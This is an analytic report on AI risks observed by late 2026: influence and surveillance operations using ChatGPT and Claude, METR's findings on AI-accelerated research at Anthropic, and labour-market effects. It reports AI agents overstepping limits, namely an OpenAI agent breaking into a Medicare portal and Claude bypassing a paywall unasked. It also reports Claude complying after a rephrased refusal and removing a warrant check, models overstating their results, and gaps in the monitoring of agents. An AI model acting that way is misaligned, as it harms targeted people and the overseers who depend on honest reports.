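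Nearly all of this comes from one person's reports on the programme's work, and officials often have reason to exaggerate in such reports. The engagement figures are more believable than the rest because they are unflattering. OpenAI also matched several claims to public traces, and found an X account that had insulted a Chinese dissident named in the reports and then, ten months later in November, attacked Takaichi. It could not check the claims about staff numbers or offline operations.

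### American data centres and a false institute

In June, OpenAI described two more groups of accounts in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026; PRC is the People's Republic of China). Both groups wrote their prompts in Chinese and used ChatGPT to produce short comments and images, which fake accounts posted on X.

The first group probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Its members posed as ordinary Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips about the auctions that help set the price of power, and posted the strips beside links to real news stories. They also asked it to write code to automate logins and to edit a report on how to keep fake Facebook accounts from being discovered.

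The second group criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Its operators asked for cartoons of President Trump that left out China's leader, Xi Jinping, and for comments in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan. One of them called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for people who flood a website with coordinated comments. A connected set of X accounts falsely claimed that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data, though OpenAI found no sign that ChatGPT had written those posts.

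OpenAI rated this activity Category One. Most of the posts it found had drawn little or no reaction, and no large genuine account had repeated the story about stolen data.

OpenAI has an interest in this subject because it depends on data centres and was one of the targets. Its evidence suggests that China did not invent American opposition to data centres, since the operators borrowed complaints that Americans already had, and almost nobody responded to them.

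The Russian campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) took far more preparation. It promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia.

OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of it under the wrong name. The site presented an Australian professor of food chemistry as a specialist in migration. An article on Germany mentioned the "Svetofor coalition", apparently because a machine translator had left the Russian word for "traffic light" unchanged.

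The operators used AI for little of this work, as far as OpenAI could tell. They used ChatGPT mainly to write posts and replies promoting the site on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and told it to hide any sign that the writer was Russian. They also had it design logos for a dozen Telegram channels. OpenAI's models did not write the articles or country reports.

The institute's accounts had few subscribers, and their posts typically got few views. But the Telegram channels had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, so OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of Category Three. OpenAI considered the institute more important than the campaign's audience so far, because the operators could have kept using it as a believable source of "research" for years.

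### Operations that borrowed an audience

One Rybar user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI later found six of them on six different X accounts. The most viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a tiny sample, but the same model wrote all of them in response to the same prompt, so the size of the account's following is a much better explanation for the difference than the quality of the text.

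The ratings from 2026 fit this explanation, since operations that used established outlets generally ranked higher than those that built their own.

| Operation | How it reached people | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan posts praising a minister | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One |
| Chinese posts on data centres and tariffs | Fake accounts on X | One |
| French advertising agency | About 70 invented news sites and more than 300 X accounts | Two |
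| International Burke Institute | Its own website, social media and Telegram channels | Low Three |
| Rybar | Telegram and X accounts with large followings | High Three |
| Invented expert on Africa | Articles in African news outlets | Low Four |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | A daily radio service | Four |

In the last of these, a Russian-speaking operator in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to prepare material for a local radio station. Investigators at All Eyes On Wagner say the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station. The operator had Claude add pro-Russian and anti-French points to the news and make it sound like the work of local journalists. Anthropic found that Claude had also drafted employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and had scored staff articles to recommend whom to dismiss.

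One operation invented an expert, "Dr Manuel Godsin", who was supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name but no credible evidence that he existed, and his photograph matched one of a law student in St Petersburg. A user who probably worked from Russia had used ChatGPT to write many of the operation's articles, sometimes asking it to avoid long dashes so that readers would not suspect AI.

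Iranian operators used the same method on a larger scale. In October, OpenAI announced that the operators had created seven fake journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). OpenAI also exposed a fake Russian think tank in Latin America. Some of the people who helped it did not know whom they were working for. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, attributed the Iranian operators' success to articles that "looked and felt and read authentic" (quoted in Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The outlets were small or medium-sized, so each article may have had few readers.

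### The false video about James Talarico

Outsiders documented the case with the widest reach in a single day. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexual abuse. More than 850,000 people viewed it on its first day, before X suspended the account.

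The social network analysis company Graphika and other researchers traced the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblowers. In 2024, the group had spread a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard, which monitors false claims online, asked several chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Google's AI search summaries and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the accusation. The search summaries cited pages that did not mention it. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article and used to head the US government's centre on foreign influence, attributes the chatbots' answers to a "data void", a period when a false claim is online but no reliable source has yet rebutted it.

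Brandt thinks a chatbot's answer carries more authority than a social media post, which is plausible, but she notes that Storm-1516 may not have been targeting chatbots. NewsGuard's test also does not measure how many voters asked the question. The 850,000 views are firmer evidence of reach, though many of the viewers may have lived outside Texas or disbelieved the video.

### Cheaper versions of old methods

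Most of these methods are older than modern AI. In 2016, Russian operators used a false persona to place articles on real American news sites, as Iranian operators did in 2026. In 2020, Russia hired freelance journalists who did not know who was paying them. An operator with ChatGPT no longer needs to hire freelancers or be able to write good English.

AI can save these operations a lot of labour. In Bangladesh, one man used 29 Claude accounts and a program he had named "fake_news_3.py" to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. He wanted the stories to be simple enough for villagers with limited literacy, and prepared them for video livestreams. The French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and took different political sides in different countries, presumably depending on who was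 paying. A Turkish company built a platform to run about 1,000 fake accounts and target voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies.

But these savings did little to help the operations find readers. Anthropic saw little real engagement with most of the French agency's articles, and found no evidence that the Malaysian platform had reached genuine communities. The platform's operators recorded millions of views for one official, but their own software had generated some of them.

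One operation used AI for work that would have been hard to do by hand. Operators linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then imitate him in live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved. The operators used archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran.

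Experiments have found that conversation is more persuasive than a single written message, and these contacts thought they were talking to someone they knew. Anthropic could not tell whether anyone changed their mind. It rated the operation Category Two, but the scale it used was built for public posts and is poorly suited to private conversations.

### Operations that nobody has found

AI companies cannot monitor operators who run open-weight models on their own computers. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that some users had moved to such models after Anthropic's safeguards or bans hindered them. Other operators switch between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) attributes an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to a group that OpenAI had banned the year before.

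The known cases may therefore come disproportionately from careless operators. The Chinese user pasted secret status reports into an American company's chatbot, which a more cautious official would not have done. Early detection also lowers the measured reach, because some operations never had time to build an audience. Anthropic stopped the French agency's network early, so its Category Two rating reflects only what the network had achieved by then.

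However, an operation that reaches millions of people has to show them content, and outsiders can study whatever it posts. Researchers traced the Talarico video without help from the company whose model may have made it. One large operation that succeeded in secret is therefore less likely than many small ones, or than a large campaign that everyone mistakes for genuine opinion. Private messages are the biggest gap in what outsiders can study, because the public and most researchers never see them.

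Detection also depends on people sharing what they find. Anthropic discovered the Kenyan operation through a tip from OpenAI and the Central African one through a tip from All Eyes On Wagner. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that this kind of cooperation between the US federal government, the states and industry was weakening before the midterms.

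### From persuasion to repression

Much of what the Chinese user described was an effort to silence people. The Breakout Scale is the wrong measure for that, because a campaign against a dissident can succeed without any readers if the dissident gives up. The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or stopped posting.

In 2023, the operators spread a false obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian with photographs of a gravestone. Voice of America reported on the false rumour that October. The operators also claimed to have posted abuse against another critic, Hui Bo, provoked him into replying and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. When OpenAI checked in November 2025, X had restricted his account, and searches for his name brought up impostors instead.

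Other methods were offline. According to the user, officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, and operators disguised themselves as US immigration officials to warn a dissident in America. A young woman in China faced arrest and interrogation on suspicion of posting a tweet that supported Taiwan. The case is therefore as much evidence of state repression as of persuasion. It is weaker evidence that AI made the repression possible, because posters and threats do not require a language model and the false obituary predates the two models the user named.

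Anthropic's September report on misuse gives clearer examples of security services using AI in their work. A Chinese office that monitors religious groups used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that had once required many teams of analysts. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. A local state security bureau wrote a manual on using AI for intelligence work and asked Claude for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

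In Syria, an operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to approach people who might inform on Uyghur fighters. The operator looked for people with money troubles and for targets who still had family in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Claude wrote messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. In Iran, a security organisation had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets, from which it picked 39 opposition accounts to watch. The organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year. A linked unit used Claude to build a browser extension that looked like a prayer timetable but secretly collected social media users' identities.

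Safeguards worked unevenly in these cases. Claude refused to write one Chinese report on suppressing unrest, but after the user rephrased the request, it named ten private citizens for police "control". It refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiles and propaganda but agreed to write much of their surveillance software. A request for code can look harmless because the code's purpose depends on who will use it.

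Some targets appear in more than one company's findings. Li Ying, who publishes protest footage from China under the name "Teacher Li", was a target in the February status reports and again in June, when ChatGPT refused to insult him. Anthropic separately found Chinese police using Claude to monitor his account. Because neither company can see the other's users, this overlap makes the February user's claims more credible.

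Klein said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target (TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*). That fits the Chinese and Iranian cases, but not the Malian one. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a system that covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The system can produce a file on any phone number, and Claude removed the step that required a warrant at the consultant's request. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the ban did not affect the system because it runs on local models.

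## Early signs in AI research, AI agents and jobs

By late 2026, there were signs that AI was speeding up AI research and that employers were hiring fewer junior staff, and an AI agent had broken into a government website during a routine task. Unlike the work of hackers and propagandists, all three can happen without anyone intending harm. AI's role is certain in the break-in, probable in the research and still disputed in the job figures.

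### Anthropic's faster progress

An intelligence explosion would start inside AI companies, where outsiders can seldom see what is happening. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let the evaluation group METR study internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks studying the data and also interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

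METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer program or language model can grade. METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests, and found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

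Other methods of calculation gave different results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gathers METR's figures.

| METR's estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
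| Overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

Including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

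Readers cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which Anthropic said could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and a colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work.

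Anthropic was probably not mainly trying to advertise its speed, though it was preparing to sell shares and might have wanted to look fast. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration". In September, Amodei had also called on the industry to slow down.

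### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the change, though other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

If AI did double the pace, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive, for reasons Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

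1. Models improve through bigger training runs and better algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while training runs grow as before, algorithms must contribute three. If algorithms normally contributed two units out of three, they would have to contribute five, or 2.5 times as much as before. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
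2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI must help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that researchers now need to be about ten times as productive.

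Anthropic staff have informally estimated their own gain at about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In May, METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly for relying on a small staff survey of this kind. Cotra's calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling, so anyone who finds a tenfold gain hard to believe has reason to doubt that AI caused most of it.

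Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that computing power for experiments has been growing too. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, not for experiments. If researchers become more productive, Anthropic has good reason to buy them more computing power to test more ideas. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × (experimental computing power)^0.45. With computing power fixed, labour must rise about 3.5-fold to double progress. If computing power doubles as well, labour only has to double. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration then falls below half.

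The disagreement is partly about what to count as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused the purchase. The distinction between software and computing power still matters for forecasts, because a company can copy software almost for free but has to wait for chips.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests that AI assistance may have had little to do with the acceleration. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. AI agents were then too weak to have caused that change. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up in the same way until late 2025, so the company may simply have adopted this kind of training later. This would also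 help explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes other developers. The objection is serious, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that might answer it.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) directly tested researchers' speed by giving participants eight hours of working time to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot shows that a newer model can save researchers a lot of time, but it covered only one task, which had a clear measure of success. Because everyone had AI, it does not measure how much faster researchers are with AI than without it.

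Counting the code that researchers write is easier but less reliable. In July, METR used the growth in Anthropic's code output to estimate that AI had more than doubled researchers' speed. One version of the calculation gave 2.3 to 2.7 times. METR warned that AI may write longer code than necessary, and that much of the extra code may be for minor tasks that researchers would previously have skipped.

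### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a capability threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. Cotra went further, judging from METR's November findings that Anthropic had already met the definition.

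On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the statements can both be true, because the first is about where the company's research is heading and the second is about a single model.

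The declaration is firmer than Anthropic's precautionary statements about biology, but it rests on a forecast that outsiders cannot yet test. METR's measurements do not show whether Anthropic has already observed a doubling, because the interval around the estimate of 1.9 includes values below and above two.

### What AI researchers still cannot do

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could do the most creative part of AI research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently devised, which neither model had seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

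Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they had already been exposed to the human method. This problem will recur in such tests, since newer models are trained on newer publications, which may contain the answer.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar pattern in two case studies. AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

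These failures are compatible with METR's findings, because a researcher with a good idea can test it much faster if AI writes the code and runs the experiments, even if AI could not have come up with the idea. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life". Epoch AI's test covered only one invention, so it cannot show how often AI would come up with others.

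In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) treats METR's assessment of the speed-up as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner than he had expected. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, as an intelligence explosion requires. A shortage of computing power for experiments has not prevented AI from speeding up research so far, but it could still slow progress later.

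### The Medicare breach

The best-documented incident with an AI agent took place on 19 June 2026. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

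*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, other personal information or passwords, or deleted anything.

In November, the government released to parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which show how slowly the news spread. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

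| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff noticed the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal had a security flaw | 88 |
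| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials had been told | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it looked back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". That explains the first 54 days of the delay, but it also means that nobody was watching closely enough to notice an agent hacking a government website. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI had by then documented the breach. It eventually sent an email to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where it went unread for about a day and a half.

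Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the incident completely unacceptable, though he described its direct effects as minor. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The breach strengthened its case for a dedicated AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027.

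### Who is responsible for an agent abroad

MacAskill and Moorhouse had asked who should be liable when an AI agent causes harm across a border. Responsibility for the Medicare breach is unusually easy to assign, because one company built the agent, ran it and gave it the task. It is less clear what Australia can do in response.

Laws against hacking usually depend on what a person knew and intended. OpenAI intended the agent to research medical spending, and nothing in the released documents suggests that anyone told it to break in. A court might still find the company negligent for running the agent without the usual safeguards while it could reach other people's computers. But compensation generally depends on the damage, which was small in this case. Australia would also have to enforce any judgment against a company based in California.

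Responsibility would be much harder to assign if, say, a customer in Singapore used an American company's agent running on servers in Ireland, and the agent broke into the same portal. The customer could say that the task was harmless, the developer could say that the customer had chosen the tools, and the server company could say that it did not know what its machines were doing.

A duty to report such incidents quickly would avoid some of these problems, because a government could enforce it without first proving intent or damage. It would also have been more useful to Australia than a lawsuit, since Services Australia could not fix the flaw until it knew about it. But the duty would not have covered the weeks before OpenAI discovered the breach, so it would need to include some requirement to monitor agents.

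The breach was one of many incidents. Fortune reported that by 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also confirmed that Claude had got past a paywall in the US state of Georgia to collect vote totals for an internal project, without being asked to. Claude did not access individual voters' records.

Public lists of incidents depend on what companies detect and choose to disclose. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research found gaps in the system that OpenAI used until at least 21 July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has since fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems.

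The breach is hard to place among the four kinds of evidence, but it counts as demonstrated harm on a very small scale. Nobody tried to misuse the agent, but it gained unauthorised access to a real government system, and AI was undoubtedly responsible.

### White-collar jobs that never appeared

Job losses are much harder to attribute to AI than break-ins are, because economists have to estimate what employment would have been without AI. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected, Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*.

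One report compares actual employment with the number of jobs expected if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs, so a general recession cannot explain the gap. The report mentions AI as a possible cause.

The timing suggests that other causes also mattered. In April 2023, ChatGPT had been out for only five months, and few companies had reorganised their work around AI. Many technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were now cutting back. The Federal Reserve had also been raising interest rates for a year, which made expansion more expensive for companies. A trend line cannot separate these causes from AI, and the size of the gap depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued.

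The gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs. This makes it easy to miss, because a company that leaves junior posts unfilled has nothing to announce. The pattern is consistent with AI taking over beginners' tasks, but also with ordinary caution, since companies worried about costs often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone.

### Call centres

Call centres are a more direct test, because answering routine questions is one of the first jobs companies gave chatbots. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported that worldwide call centre employment had fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023.

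The worldwide total is informative because companies have long moved call-centre jobs from rich countries to poorer ones, which reduces employment in Britain or the United States but not the total. The decline began in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots spread, but comparing employment with an earlier peak does not show what caused the fall. Customers have also been switching to apps and websites that let them solve problems without talking to anyone, some of which don't use AI.

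But the industry seems to be growing in the Philippines, one of its main centres. The country's industry association told The Straits Times that contact centres and related firms had added about 60,000 workers in 2025. The association counts a wider group of businesses than Revelio Labs does, and work may still be moving to the Philippines while the worldwide total shrinks. The worldwide fall, about 5% in nearly three years, is also much smaller than the collapse many people predicted.

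Some workers end up earning less even if they quickly find other work, and unemployment figures would not show this loss. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of those who left call centres for another job went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most careful evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied monthly data on millions of American workers from ADP, the country's largest payroll company. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. Software development and customer service ranked high, while jobs such as nursing aide ranked low.

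Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6% among people aged 22 to 25 but rose by 6% to 9% among older workers. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022.

These figures alone could reflect a bad period for the companies that employ many young programmers, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same company in the same month. If a bank lost customers and cut its whole workforce by a tenth, its young programmers and young branch staff would be equally affected, and the comparison would show no effect of AI. It would show an effect if only the number of programmers fell. On this measure, employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed.

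Two further findings point towards AI. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and did not appear where they mainly use it to help them work or learn. The result also held when the economists left out technology companies, which had gone through the largest boom and bust in hiring. The economists suggest that AI can replace the textbook knowledge beginners bring to a job more easily than the know-how older workers have gained from experience.

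The comparison cannot rule out every other cause. Higher interest rates may lead a bank to postpone new software while keeping its branches open, which would hurt young programmers more than their colleagues. American openings for software developers began to fall in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. ADP's customers may also differ from other employers. The study is strong evidence that something specific to jobs exposed to AI hurt young workers after 2022, and AI is the most plausible single cause, but the economists could not observe which companies had actually adopted it.

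### Studies that find little effect

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about their use of chatbots in 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. It compared changes in pay and hours between workers who had adopted chatbots and those who had not, and made the same comparison between workplaces. It found no significant effect in any of the occupations, and the margins of error ruled out average changes larger than 1%. Workers reported that chatbots saved them about 3% of their time.

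This is strong evidence against large effects on the average Danish worker by the end of 2024, but weaker evidence about young Americans. An average across all ages can hide losses among beginners, and a survey of people with jobs leaves out those who never got one. The chatbots of 2024 were also much less capable than the AI agents of 2026.

*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Yale Budget Lab, 2025) found no discernible disruption in the American labor market as a whole 33 months after ChatGPT's release. It measured how quickly the mix of occupations had changed by calculating the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the earlier mix, and it compared the result with the years when computers and the internet spread through workplaces. The mix had changed only slightly faster than in the internet's early years, and the change had begun before ChatGPT's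 release.

The Yale measure would detect widespread job losses across many occupations, but could easily miss a fall in employment among workers under 26, who are a small part of the workforce. The three 2025 studies could therefore all be right, with AI reducing openings for beginners in a few occupations while most workers notice little change. The data in all three end by autumn 2025, before companies began using the far more capable agents of 2026. The 2026 figures from the Burning Glass Institute and Revelio Labs are more recent, but their methods are much less able to isolate AI's effect.

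Economists could learn more by repeating the Stanford comparison with payroll data from 2026 and adding records of when each company began using AI agents. If AI is the cause, hiring of beginners should fall first and most at companies that adopted agents earliest. If interest rates or pandemic over-hiring were the main cause, hiring should recover as those pressures ease, whether or not a company uses AI.

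## The order observed compared with the orders proposed

By December 2026, AI had helped people steal data and had probably made it harder for some beginners to find work. Nobody had shown that it had swung an election or helped anyone build a biological weapon. Which challenge came first depends on the kind of evidence used.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence published before December 2025, with guidance from more than 100 experts. Some of the earlier dates below come from this review. It also documents fraud and fake sexual images, both of which the British government had listed among its digital risks in 2023.

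| Challenge | Measured capability | Developer's declaration | Attempted use | Demonstrated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and fake sexual images | By 2025: people took cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases | None found | Before 2024 | Before 2024 |
| Job loss | By 2025: productivity gains of 20–60% in most controlled studies | None found | Spring 2023: writing jobs on one freelance platform fell by 2% | Spring 2023: writers' earnings on that platform fell by 5.2% |
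| Mass persuasion | 2024: conversations with AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories | None found | 2024: foreign operations experimented with AI before the US election | None found for opinions or votes |
| Cyberattack | 2024: Google's Big Sleep found an exploitable flaw in SQLite | By September 2026: GPT-6 Astra met OpenAI's Critical threshold | 2024: attackers used AI to deceive victims | September 2025: break-ins by a spying operation that used Claude Code |
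| Biological weapons | May 2025: Anthropic's planning trial of Claude Opus 4 | May 2025: Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution | None clear; Anthropic found suspicious research from May 2026 | None found |
| Agents acting without permission | 2024: models disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests | None found | Does not apply | June 2026: an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare portal |
| Faster AI research | July 2026: METR estimated researchers' speed from Anthropic's code output | November 2026: Anthropic said it had met its threshold | Does not apply | None found |

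"None found" means that no clear case is publicly known. Attempted use does not apply to the last two rows because nobody in those cases was trying to do harm. For jobs, attempted use means that clients or employers had AI do work that people used to do.

Concentrated power has no row because there is no agreed test for it. The nearest evidence is that security services are using AI for surveillance, which strengthens governments that already held power.

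### How the order changes with the evidence

Judged by AI developers' declarations, biological weapons come early in the observed order. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied their safeguards against this risk in 2025. Google DeepMind added protections the same year, after its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model triggered an early warning for biological and chemical risk. More than eighteen months after the first of these decisions, there is no known victim of a biological weapon made with AI's help.

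Influence operations come early in the order if judged by attempted use, but they have little measured effect. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that AI made only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. They say persuasion may be harder outside the laboratory because getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, and because people have more to lose by being wrong about something real. The false video about James Talarico in October 2026 had an obvious victim, but nobody has shown that it changed any votes.

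Job loss is surprisingly early if a small effect counts. Freelance writers' earnings fell only four months after ChatGPT's release, two years before any company applied its biological safeguards. But this was one occupation on one website, and the same review found no effect on overall employment in the United States or Denmark. If only a fall in national employment counts, job loss has not arrived.

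Cyberattack is the only challenge with an entry in every column, so its arrival is the best established. Its last entry, the spying operation of September 2025, is its weakest. The operation had real victims, but a well-resourced group could probably have broken into the same organisations without AI.

### Amodei's three stages

In July 2023, Amodei listed misinformation and propaganda among the risks that were present or imminent. Propagandists were using AI by 2024, so he was right about this, though it was the easiest part of his forecast to get right.

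His second stage, from mid-2025 to mid-2026, is a better test. He expected AI to become much better at science and engineering, and it did. Bengio and colleagues describe AI "co-scientists" that rediscovered unpublished findings, and a model that designed a heavily modified virus, which infects only bacteria. The first biological safeguards came two months before this stage began.

Amodei had warned of a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing pieces of a biological attack, but in the Active Site trial of summer 2025, novices with AI completed the main laboratory tasks no more often than those without it. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of that size with 2026 models, so the later part of the period his warning covered remains largely untested.

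Amodei named cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology in the same stage but was most worried about biology. Of these, only cybersecurity has produced clear harm. The Medicare breach also fell within his second stage, although he placed the dangers of autonomous systems in the third. The error is minor, because he gave no date for the third stage and was mainly concerned about far worse events.

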